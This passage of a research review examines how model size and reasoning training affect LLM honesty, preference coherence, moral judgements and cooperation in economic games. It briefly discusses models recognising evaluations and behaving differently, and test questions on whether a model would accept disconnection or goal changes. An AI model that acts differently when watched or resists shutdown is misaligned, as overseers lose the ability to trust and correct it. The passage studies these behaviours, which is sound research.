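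Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that it gives nearly the same answer every time. GRPO learns from differences in reward between sampled answers, so nearly identical answers provide little training signal. If they are right, someone who studied only models trained with DPO and then GRPO might conclude that GRPO hardly affects values, when the earlier DPO training was the reason for the small effect.

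The choice of SFT examples can matter in the same way. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a language model to play chess. When they first used SFT to train it to name the best move directly, reinforcement learning produced reasoning that didn't match the move it chose. Using sequences of several moves for SFT instead led to a model that was about as strong and whose reasoning matched its moves.

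#### Fresh reinforcement learning runs

The best design is to take one model family at several sizes, give each model the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then run the same reinforcement learning on all of them. The starting models shouldn't have had any earlier reinforcement learning. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model saved straight after SFT, because developers have already tuned finished models to balance performance across many tests. Researchers can also keep the starting model the same and change only the reward. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training o3-mini models with graders that favoured either bad advice or good advice. A change that appears under both rewards is more likely to come from reinforcement learning in general than from what the reward favoured.

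Testing one model family may not be enough to tell the effects apart. *Beyond SFT* reports that the same kind of safety training clearly helped a distilled Qwen model but made almost no difference to a small Granite model.

"The same reinforcement learning" is also hard to define for models of different sizes. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when its sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. Given the same problems, a small model may therefore learn mainly from the easy ones and a large model from the hard ones. Researchers could instead match the two models on computing power or on improvement in accuracy, and each choice could lead to a different conclusion about the effect of size.

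### A worked example

Suppose researchers save a small and a large model from one family at three stages: as a chat model, after SFT on reasoning traces, and after reinforcement learning. They give all six versions an honesty test. The scores below are invented percentages of honest answers.

| Stage | Small model | Large model | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 60 | 64 | +4 |
| After SFT on traces | 53 | 54 | +1 |
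| After reinforcement learning | 52 | 50 | −2 |
| **Total effect of reasoning training** | **−8** | **−14** | |

The larger model is more honest than the smaller one at the chat stage but less honest after reasoning training, so the effect of size here depends on the training stage. Reasoning training lowers honesty at both sizes, and most of the fall comes from SFT rather than from reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In the small model, SFT accounts for 7 of the 8 points lost (60 to 53) and reinforcement learning for 1 (53 to 52). In the large model, SFT accounts for 10 of the 14 points lost and reinforcement learning for 4.

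Reasoning training lowers honesty by 14 points in the large model and by 8 points in the small one. The interaction is the difference between these total effects, −14 − (−8) = −6 points. SFT and reinforcement learning each account for 3 points of that difference.

Suppose a company had released only the small chat model (60) and, a year later, the large reasoning model (50). The 10-point fall can be divided between size and reasoning training in two equally valid ways. If size changes first, it adds 4 points and reasoning training then removes 14. If reasoning training comes first, it removes 8 points and size then removes 2. Size therefore raises or lowers the score depending on the order of the calculation. Researchers need the scores for the large chat model and the small reasoning model even to notice this problem.

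### Why the two causes may not simply add up

There is experimental evidence for interactions of this sort, though so far it concerns skills. Shen and colleagues combined different amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning in 36 ways and summarised the results in one equation:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log<sub>10</sub> C − log<sub>10</sub> C<sub>ref</sub>)

The score is the share of chess puzzles solved at the first attempt. L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and C<sub>ref</sub> a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in C adds g to the score. If the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning simply added up, g would be the same for every model.

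The value of g rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84). The number of parameters had a weaker effect. With the same amount of pretraining text, larger models improved only slightly faster. The effects of parameter count and amount of text may therefore need to be tested separately. Comparing models of different sizes that were all trained on the same text could miss an interaction that depends mostly on the amount of text.

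The loss at the end of pretraining also predicted the score after a given amount of reinforcement learning, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.99. It predicted the score before reinforcement learning less well. A difference between two base models can therefore be hard to see until after further training.

The researchers' maths model, saved at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion training tokens, showed the same pattern. This is evidence that the amount of training text matters, but it does not test the effect of parameter count because the model came in only one size. The equation also applies only while scores are still rising, because a model that already solves most puzzles has little room to improve.

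The interaction can even have a threshold. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic problems set in different situations, such as a zoo or a school. Reinforcement learning taught the model to solve problems set in one kind of situation, even the hardest ones, when that situation made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1% or less. Reinforcement learning also added new ability only when its problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining.

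All of these experiments directly rewarded the skill being measured. Honesty towards a user may change only as a side effect, so it might not follow the same pattern.

### How many test questions are enough?

Suppose a model gives a dishonest answer to 25% of 76 questions. The standard error of that rate is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 76), or about 5 points, so the 95% interval extends about 10 points on either side, from 15% to 35%. For the difference between two such models, scored independently, the interval is about ±14 points.

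If the worked example had used 76 questions, even the large model's fall of 14 points would have been uncertain, with an interval of ±16 points. The interaction would have been −6 ± 22 points, which is less certain because it combines the errors of four scores. The researchers would need about 2,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction that small.

They can do better by giving both models the same questions and comparing the answers one by one, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommend. The variance of the difference is then

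Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where A and B are the two models' scores on a question. If the models tend to fail on the same questions, the covariance is positive and the error shrinks. Suppose that only the large chat model is honest on 18% of the questions and only the large reasoning model on 4%. The difference is still 14 points, but the interval falls to about ±10, which excludes zero.

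Rewording a question adds less evidence than asking a new one, because a model's answers to different versions of the same question resemble each other. Kaplan wrote six versions of each of 30 questions, so he treated them as 30 independent items rather than 180. In his data, the similarity between answers multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

Repeating a test can also change the result. Latif and colleagues gave one model extra safety training and compared it with the original twice, using settings that should have reproduced the same answers. The unsafe rate was 3.0 points higher after the training in one comparison and 5.5 points lower in the other. They based their main results on eight sampled answers per prompt instead. Those samples show only how much one trained model's answers vary. A second training run with a different random seed might produce a model with somewhat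 different values, so the strongest studies repeat the training as well as the test.

### What can distort the scores?

More questions don't help if the test measures different things in different models. Base models are the most obvious case. *VAL-Bench* (2025), which tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent, included one base model. That model went along with whatever argument each prompt called for and got the lowest score. A program that continues text would be expected to do this, so the result is weak evidence about the values that pretraining produced. Liu and colleagues first gave every base model some SFT so that it would reply with an option number. They used a balanced mixture of opinions, which mostly left the model without a strong preference for either group. This is a sensible solution, but it means the starting point is no longer a pure base model.

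Reasoning models often fail to reach a final answer. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, gave one to only 63.8% of the prompts on one of the safety tests that Latif and colleagues used, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%, but running out of space is not the same as refusing. Discarding unfinished replies and asking again can also bias the results. Kaplan did this in his main experiments, and later found signs that the longest chains of reasoning came with the most drift. Researchers should at least report how many answers are missing for each model.

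Moral tests have a similar problem. Kini and colleagues report that models given supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces classified 25.7% of short ethical scenarios correctly, compared with 59.1% for chat models. But the fine-tuned models refused 82.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the chat models, so much of the gap in accuracy is probably due to failing to answer rather than a change in moral judgement.

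Most studies use another AI model to judge the answers, and judges disagree. Even the same judge can reach different verdicts with thinking on and off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that on safety questions, the judge was right only with thinking on in 6.2% of cases and only with thinking off in 2.7%. Rates from different judges are therefore not comparable. Comparisons between two models are more reliable if the same judge scored both, because a constant bias cancels out. The bias doesn't cancel if the judge is more lenient toward long, careful-sounding answers, because reasoning training makes such answers more common.

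The measured effect of thinking also depends on whether the judge reads the reasoning or only the answer. When Latif and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the written reasoning or the answer was unsafe, turning thinking on raised the unsafe rate by 5.2 to 13.4 points, a clearer increase than for answers alone. Some of that increase may come from the definition, because a model with thinking off has no separate reasoning for a judge to mark unsafe.

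Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Kaplan cites research showing that this ability grows with model size. That would be a serious confound, since a large model could seem to have better values than a small one merely because it spots tests better. Two AI judges gave his own questions an average rating of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests. The models drifted no less on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others. This is mildly reassuring, but the models may still have treated all the questions as tests.

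## Does size or reasoning make a model's preferences more consistent?

Some of the best evidence for the scale hypothesis is that larger models contradict themselves less often when they choose between outcomes. Two later studies complicate this result. In one, reasoning before answering improved consistency more than size did. In the other, mistakes became less consistent as reasoning grew longer. The three studies use different measures, so how their results fit together depends on what each one tested.

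### Fitting one ranking to a model's choices

Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between outcomes such as "You receive $10" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's", usually running each prompt ten times. Their 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so an algorithm picked the most informative ones. These were mainly pairs of outcomes with similar estimated values and few earlier comparisons.

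The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² instead of a fixed number. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 1, the formula gives Φ(0.71), so the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The fitting program looks for the means and variances that best reproduce the choices. The researchers then checked how well the result predicted other choices, which they had left out of the fitting. Accurate predictions suggest that one ranking lies behind the choices.

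Accuracy rose steadily with scale, and cycles fell below 1% of triples in the largest models. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible results for three pairs are circular. Larger models also made the same choice more often when the order of the options was swapped. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

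This doesn't show that size was the cause. Several of the main plots order the models by their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rather than by number of parameters. The models listed for most of the experiments are all chat models, from a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion. Without base models to compare, we can't tell whether pretraining or later training produced the consistency. The list also has no reasoning models, so reasoning training can't have caused the trend.

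Small models may also look inconsistent because they don't fully understand the question, which could explain part of the trend. When a model has no clear preference, it often picks the same letter regardless of the order of the options. Averaging over both orders turns this pattern into a 50–50 preference. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the pattern as indifference because the averaging makes the fitted rankings more accurate. But a model that couldn't follow the question might also pick the same letter both times.

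*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models and outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average. Size made no visible difference, with 93.6% for Qwen3.5-9B and 93.4% for the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The test is probably now too easy to tell current models apart. The paper also reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour, so a model whose choices fit a ranking well doesn't necessarily act on that ranking.

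### Is there really only one ranking?

Even when a single ranking predicts most of a model's choices, the exceptions can follow a pattern. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether models follow strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter rule than avoiding cycles. If a model picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, it should pick x over z at least 80% of the time. Picking x over z only 60% of the time would break the rule without creating a cycle. All the models broke the rule significantly often on all the datasets, and random noise around a single ranking could not explain the violations.

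This is evidence against the simplest version of the single-ranking idea, but weaker evidence against the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues. The rule assumes equal noise for every outcome, whereas their model gives each outcome its own variance. If the value of x is very uncertain, a language model might pick x over both y and z only slightly more than half the time, even though it almost always picks y over z. That would break the rule, but the outcomes would still have a single ranking by mean value.

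The results differ for moral choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), no model ranked moral principles consistently across all 12 sets of short scenarios, which varied in severity and presentation order. But when choices were consistent, a single ranking usually explained them. Only 22% of the results met the conditions for a mixture of several rankings.

A model's apparent preferences also depend on the type of question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests six models on different kinds of questions about the same offers. No model's numerical answers could all have come from one underlying utility. Sometimes changing the type of question reversed which offer the model appeared to prefer. A ranking fitted to one kind of question may therefore be a poor predictor of answers to another.

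### A stricter test

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They think a real preference should extend to new cases, so a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

To test this, they took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three less desirable and three more desirable versions of each. Each resulting series, which they call a ladder, might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. They then checked whether GPT-5.5 agreed with the intended order, and kept 100 of 146 ladders.

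Each of the seven versions then competed against the same 30 comparison statements. A model made each choice 20 times, ten times with the options in each order. For one ladder and one comparison statement, this produces seven win rates, the shares of trials in which the model chose the ladder's outcome. The win rate should never fall as the outcome gets better. Ajayi and colleagues call this strict monotonicity, and they illustrate it with two curves:

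| Version of the outcome | 1 (worst) | 2 | 3 | 4 (original) | 5 | 6 | 7 (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The second curve fails because version 5 is better than version 4 but wins slightly less often. A model's score is the percentage of its 3,000 curves that pass.

A curve fails if it dips even slightly at any of its six steps, so the scores look worse than the underlying behaviour. A model that got each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass on only 53% of its curves. The average score over 16 model settings was 59.5%.

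When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest GPT-5.4 model, did so 95.8% of the time with reasoning off, yet only 25.3% of its curves passed. It had trouble applying the same order when it compared those versions with something else.

### What reasoning and size did in GPT-5.4

Ajayi and colleagues tested three GPT-5.4 models with reasoning off and on. The scores are percentages of curves that passed.

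| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | +32.9 |
| Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | +20.2 |
| Standard | 41.3 | 58.6 | +17.3 |
| **Standard minus Nano** | **+16.0** | **+0.4** | |

Turning on reasoning makes a larger difference than moving from the smallest model, Nano, to the largest, Standard. Reasoning adds 32.9 points to Nano and 17.3 to Standard. Moving from Nano to Standard adds 16.0 points with reasoning off but only 0.4 with it on. Scores also don't rise steadily with size, since Mini beats Standard in both modes.

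These differences are less precise than they would be with 3,000 independent curves per model, because curves from the same ladder share their wording. If all 30 curves from a ladder tended to pass or fail together, the margin of error for a difference between two models would be about 14 points. The gain from reasoning in Nano is well above that, but the 16.0-point gap between Nano and Standard is only slightly above it.

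The large gains also occurred in only one family, GPT-5.4. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 76.0% to 80.1% and Nemotron-3-Super from 71.9% to 74.0%, while GLM-4.5-Hybrid fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. The GPT-5.4 models improved the most despite having the least room to reason, since the researchers limited them to 150 or 200 tokens of output and allowed the other three up to 3,000.

#### What the comparison leaves open

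OpenAI hasn't disclosed the sizes of the GPT-5.4 models or how it trained them. Nano and Mini may have learned partly from a larger model, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that such distillation could itself make preferences more coherent. If so, comparing Mini with Standard would mostly measure a difference in training.

The researchers also changed the prompt with the reasoning setting. They told the models to answer with only "A" or "B" when reasoning was off, and to take their time and reason through the question when it was on. The gain could come partly from these instructions. Turning reasoning on or off also doesn't test the effect of reasoning training.

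A flat curve also counts as a pass, so a model that always rejected the ladder's outcome, however good it became, would get full marks. The share of curves with a statistically reliable upward trend fell when reasoning was on, from 86.1% to 76.8% in Nano, from 82.3% to 70.0% in Mini, and from 77.2% to 66.3% in Standard. Some of the improvement may therefore come from flatter curves.

For Nano, this can't be the whole explanation. With reasoning on, at least 35.0% of its curves must both pass and show an upward trend, because the shares that do each (58.2% and 76.8%) add up to 135.0%. With reasoning off, at most 25.3% could do both. For Mini and Standard, the published percentages don't show whether the number of curves that do both rose at all.

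The study also includes one base model, GLM-4.5 Base, which scored 10.1%, while the hybrid version scored 79.5% with reasoning off. Later training may not explain this gap, because the researchers scored the base model from the probabilities it gave to each answer, whereas the other models had to write a choice. If those probabilities went into the curves directly, exact ties would be rare, and tiny dips would make curves fail that might otherwise have counted as flat.

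### Are mistakes consistent?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. They wanted to know whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

When a model attempts the same question repeatedly, bias is the distance between its average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error.

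Suppose a question has two options and a model picks the wrong one with probability q. If error is the squared difference between the model's answer and the correct one, the total error is 2q, bias² is 2q² and the variance is 2q(1 − q). Error-incoherence, the variance's share of the total error, is then 1 − q. A model that is always wrong scores 0, because its mistake never varies. A model that is wrong half the time scores 0.5, and one that is wrong a tenth of the time scores 0.9. The most accurate of the three scores highest, so a higher score doesn't mean that a model makes more mistakes. The main results use KL divergence instead of squared differences, but both versions gave similar results.

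#### The effect of size

Hägele and colleagues collected 30 answers to each MMLU question from Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, with thinking on. They sorted the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough guide to difficulty. Larger models were more accurate at every level, and their remaining mistakes on the easiest questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence, the share of error due to inconsistent answers (variance) rather than systematic mistakes (bias), stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell faster than variance on these questions as models grew.

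A toy experiment gave a clearer result. The researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the target, but again their bias shrank faster than their variance.

#### The effect of longer reasoning

Qwen3 and products such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini made more erratic mistakes on questions that led to longer reasoning. Those questions are also harder, so the researchers compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was clearly higher in the half with longer reasoning.

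This still doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model erratic, because a model may reason at length on a particular attempt when it is already confused. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, the setting that controls how much a model may reason, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Changing the budget is closer to an experiment, so this result is better evidence about cause. It suggests that more reasoning helps a little or makes no difference.

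Some of the questions were about advanced AI risks, a topic closer to values. They asked, for example, whether a model would accept being disconnected or having its goals changed. Mistakes on these questions were also more erratic when reasoning was longer. Sonnet 4 gave a different response to one question about disconnection in nearly every sample. In another version of the test, the researchers removed the answer options and compared numerical representations of the answers' meaning. They couldn't calculate bias without a correct answer, but the answers varied more in meaning as reasoning grew longer.

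#### How far the result goes

Hägele and colleagues conclude in their summary of the work that failures become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment" as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer. A forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper defines "incoherence" in a narrow technical sense but relies on the everyday meaning in its presentation. The two-option example supports this objection, because few people would call a model incoherent for being right nine times out of ten.

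Another post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments can't support the paper's conclusion because an explanation unrelated to the models themselves would also fit the results. The argument has some merit, since in the two-option example error-incoherence rises automatically as accuracy improves. But that can't explain everything, because on easy questions larger models were both more accurate and less erratic. The measurements are useful evidence about how answers vary, but much weaker evidence about whether a future model would pursue a goal of its own.

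### Do the three results conflict?

| Study | What counts as inconsistent | Larger models | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Preferences that form cycles or fit no single ranking | More consistent | Not tested |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Choosing a better version of an outcome less often than a worse one | No steady trend | More consistent in GPT-5.4, mixed elsewhere |
| Hägele and colleagues | Mistakes that vary between attempts | More consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest | Less consistent when reasoning runs long, slightly more consistent with a larger budget in most models |

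The results on mistakes don't contradict the other two. Bias is defined relative to a correct answer, and whether a kayak is better than a parrot has no correct answer. A model could give inconsistent answers to a physics problem and still have consistent preferences about kayaks and parrots, or the reverse.

The two studies of preferences come closer to a real disagreement, and GPT-5.4 Mini was tested both ways. The fitted rankings in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* predicted 94.3% of the model's held-out choices, but only 54.1% or 74.3% of its ladder curves passed, depending on whether reasoning was on. Much of the difference must come from the tests. Three outcomes drawn at random from the original 500 might be an asteroid impact, a kayak and $10, which are easy to rank. The outcomes in a ladder differ only slightly, and one reversal among seven is enough to fail.

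The failures aren't all trivial, however. Ajayi and colleagues report that win rates were usually close to 0 or 1, so a dip can be a complete reversal. A model might prefer version 5 to version 4 and version 4 to the comparison statement, but the comparison statement to version 5. Mazeika and colleagues found this kind of cycle to be rare. Their finding probably holds for large differences between outcomes and is less reliable for small ones.

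The two studies suggest that very small or old chat models lack a stable ranking and that somewhat larger ones have one. There is little sign that increasing size further helps. On the ladder test, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) scored 60.0% and a Ministral model (3 billion parameters) scored 58.2%, about the same as GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning on.

### Is consistency humanlike?

None of these tests gave people the same choices, so nobody knows what share of a person's curves would pass. Ajayi and colleagues expect a coherent agent to score nearly 100%, but people may not meet that standard, so a model that scored 100% might be less humanlike than one that scored 70%.

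Scores were lowest for personal freedom and religion, on which human writers disagree, and highest for life and species, on which they disagree less. This suggests that the models' inconsistency might come from contradictions in the human writing they were trained on, as the imitation hypothesis would predict. The evidence is thin, because these categories contained only one to four ladders each.

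Larger models seem to choose between present and future rewards more like people do, which makes their choices less consistent. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different amount up to five years later. As models became more capable, their choices fit hyperbolic discounting better, a pattern people also tend to follow. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward's value is proportional to 1/(1 + kn), where n is the delay and k sets how steeply the value falls.

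Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference as time passes. With k = 1 and delays in months, $1,000 now is worth more than $1,500 next month, which is worth $750 today. But $1,000 in 12 months is worth $77 today, and $1,500 in 13 months is worth $107. Someone with these preferences would plan to wait for the larger sum, then change their mind when the smaller one became available. Under exponential discounting, which fitted the models less well, the order would never change. The researchers always made the earlier payment immediate, so they didn't observe such a reversal directly.

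*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares models with people more directly, by giving gambles to 20 language models and running a matching experiment with human participants. Reasoning models came close to maximising the expected payoff. Their choices changed little with the order of the options, whether the wording emphasised gains or losses, or whether they were given the odds or a history of past results. Chat models were sensitive to all of these and considerably less rational, but their choices were slightly more like the human participants' choices.

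Unlike the ladder test, this study compares models with different training. Based on comparisons between pairs of open models, Ge and colleagues suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key factor behind the difference. The two models in a pair can differ in more than one training step, so the cause could be rewards for correct answers or imitation of another model's reasoning. Either way, the models that were more consistent about risk also behaved less like people.

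## Do reasoning models judge and cooperate less like people?

The gambles in Ge and colleagues' study affected only the player. Moral dilemmas and games of cooperation also involve other people's interests, so they test values more directly. In moral dilemmas, reasoning models' judgments are on average slightly closer to people's than other models' judgments are. In several games, reasoning models cooperate much less than chat models. But chat models often cooperate more than people do, so cooperating less can make a model either more or less humanlike.

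### Whom should a self-driving car spare?

The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which people chose what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid a fatal crash. For example, the car might either stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians or swerve and kill a young passenger. The experiment collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, on such dilemmas. Different modes of one model, such as thinking on and thinking off, count as separate configurations. The dilemmas varied nine factors: the characters' age, sex, fitness, social status, species and number, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve.

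For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much a change in it shifted the model's choices when nothing else changed. If a model spares a group 70% of the time when its members are young and 40% of the time when they are elderly, the effect of age is 0.3. The distance from people combines all nine effects:

D = √Σ<sub>k</sub> (m<sub>k</sub> − h<sub>k</sub>)²

Here m<sub>k</sub> is the effect of factor k on the model's choices and h<sub>k</sub> is its average effect on people's choices.

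Very different models can be equally far from people. Suppose there were only two factors, number and age, with human effects of 0.5 and 0.2. A model that chose at random would have effects of 0 and 0. A model that always saved the larger group and ignored age would have effects of 1 and 0. Both would be 0.54 away from people.

Distance fell as models grew, roughly following a power law:

D ∝ S<sup>−0.10</sup>

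where S is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger was therefore about 21% closer to people. Size accounted for half of the variation between configurations (R² = 0.50), and the small ones differed from each other more than the large ones did.

Takemoto then fitted a regression that included reasoning. Leaving out its terms for release date and model family, it was

log<sub>10</sub> D = a − 0.12 · log<sub>10</sub> S − 0.16 · R + 0.057 · R · log<sub>10</sub> S

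where R is 1 with reasoning and 0 without. The negative coefficient of R means that reasoning brings a small model closer to people. The positive interaction (β = 0.057, p = 0.024) means that this benefit shrinks as models grow. If S is in billions of parameters, the equation gives these effects:

| Size of model | Difference in distance with reasoning |
|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −31% |
| 10 billion | −21% |
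| 100 billion | −10% |
| 1 trillion | +3% |

Reasoning therefore makes almost no difference in the largest models. Takemoto suggests that very large models already have much of what reasoning provides. Another possibility is that small models often misread the dilemmas and choose partly at random. Reasoning could then bring them closer to people by helping them understand the question, without changing their preferences.

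#### What a regression across families cannot settle

The result is weak evidence against the worry that reasoning training makes models judge less like people, because R has the same value for a model that went through separate reasoning training and for the version of a chat model with thinking switched on. The coefficient therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of reasoning while answering.

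The effect of size is also uncertain. Takemoto had to use published estimates for the size of GPT and Claude models. He also mostly left out base models, so a larger model might be closer to people because it imitates human text better, or because its developer put more work into its later training. He used release date as a stand-in for such improvements, and it added nothing to the fit (p = 0.76), but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so there was little variation in date to test.

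The 75 configurations are also not independent, because some share weights and others are successive versions of one model, such as DeepSeek V3, V3.1 and V3.2. The regression accounts for differences between families but not for these closer relationships, so the interaction is probably less certain than its p-value of 0.024 suggests.

In contrast, Zhang and colleagues' comparison with the World Values Survey found that closed models, which were mostly larger, were further from people than small open ones. A model can be close to people on one subject, such as car crashes, and far from them on another, such as religion or family.

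### Less giving in one-shot games

Economists study cooperation with simple games in which the choices have a price. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting, or betraying the other, two of them appear repeatedly in research on language models:

- In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to share with another, who has no say.
- In a public goods game, the members of a group choose what to pay into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally.

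Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, began with a four-player public goods game. The experimenter doubled the pot and split it equally, so each point a player contributed returned only half a point to that player. But if all four contributed all their points, each player's points doubled.

GPT-4o, a chat model, contributed in 96% of trials when it answered at once. When prompted to work through 15 steps first, it contributed in 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first decision had a similar effect. These prompts didn't change the model's weights, so deliberation can alter a chat model's choices without reasoning training. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest", so part of the effect may come from the content of the steps.

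The researchers then compared four pairs of models, running each game 100 times. The dictator column shows the average share given away, and the other columns show how often the model cooperated.

| Model | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3% | 2% |
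| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version gave or cooperated less in every game, but the size of the difference varied widely. Only the Claude pair compares the same model with thinking on and off, and its cooperation fell by just four and six points. The falls of 76 points or more in the OpenAI and Gemini pairs come from comparing separately released models, whose training may differ in many ways. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, so its low rate must have another cause.

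Li and Shirado also tested whether models would pay to punish players who treated someone else badly. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. The researchers conclude that o1 withdraws from costly efforts on others' behalf rather than being hostile to them. DeepSeek's models didn't show the same pattern. In the same game, DeepSeek-R1 punished in all 100 trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 95.

Finally, they put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game, telling them only that future interactions were uncertain. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. GPT-4o responded by contributing less over time, while o1 contributed somewhat more, but in groups with two of each, the overall contribution rate still ended below 50%.

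### A game with rewards and punishments

People often keep cooperation going by rewarding those who contribute and punishing those who don't. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether models do the same. Seven players played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round they received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which let members reward and punish each other. They then decided how many tokens to contribute, and the experimenter multiplied the contributions by 1.6. With all seven players in one group, a player got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token they contributed.

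A punishment cost the punisher one token and its target three. A reward cost the giver one token and gave the recipient one. If everyone in the group with sanctions contributed everything and spent nothing on sanctions, each player would end the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributed. The prompts contained the rules but no goal for the models.

The human figures below come from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, on which the researchers based their design.

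| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every chat model. Since people contributed nearly everything, the reasoning models were less humanlike. But o3-mini at medium and high effort came closest to people in its use of sanctions. People punished more often than they rewarded, while the chat models relied mostly on rewards.

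None of these reasoning models has a chat counterpart with the same starting point, so the table can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. It does include o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, and the model contributed more as effort increased. If longer reasoning made models selfish, o3-mini's contributions should have fallen. The evidence is thin, because the researchers ran the high-effort version only once, and in that run some players contributed nearly everything and others almost nothing.

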